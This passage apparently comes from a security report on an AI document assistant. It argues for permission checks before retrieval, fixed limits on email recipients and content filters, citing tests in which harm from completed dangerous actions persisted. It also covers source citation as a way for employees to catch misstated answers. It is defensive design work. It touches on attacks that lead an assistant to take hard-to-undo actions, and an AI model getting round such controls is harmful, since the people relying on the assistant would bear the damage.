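The stronger evidence supports putting permissions first wherever an action is hard to undo. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the harm almost always remained once a dangerous action was complete. For the document assistant, this means checking access before the retriever returns any passage and setting fixed limits on email recipients. Filters can then mainly check the content of passages and answers, where a missed attack is often easier to correct.

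If the assistant links each claim to its source document, the employee can also check its answers. For example, an employee who is about to refuse a customer's refund can open the warranty terms and read them. This would expose an answer that misstates its source, but not a source that is itself false. It would help with a missing document only if the employee knew that the document existed.
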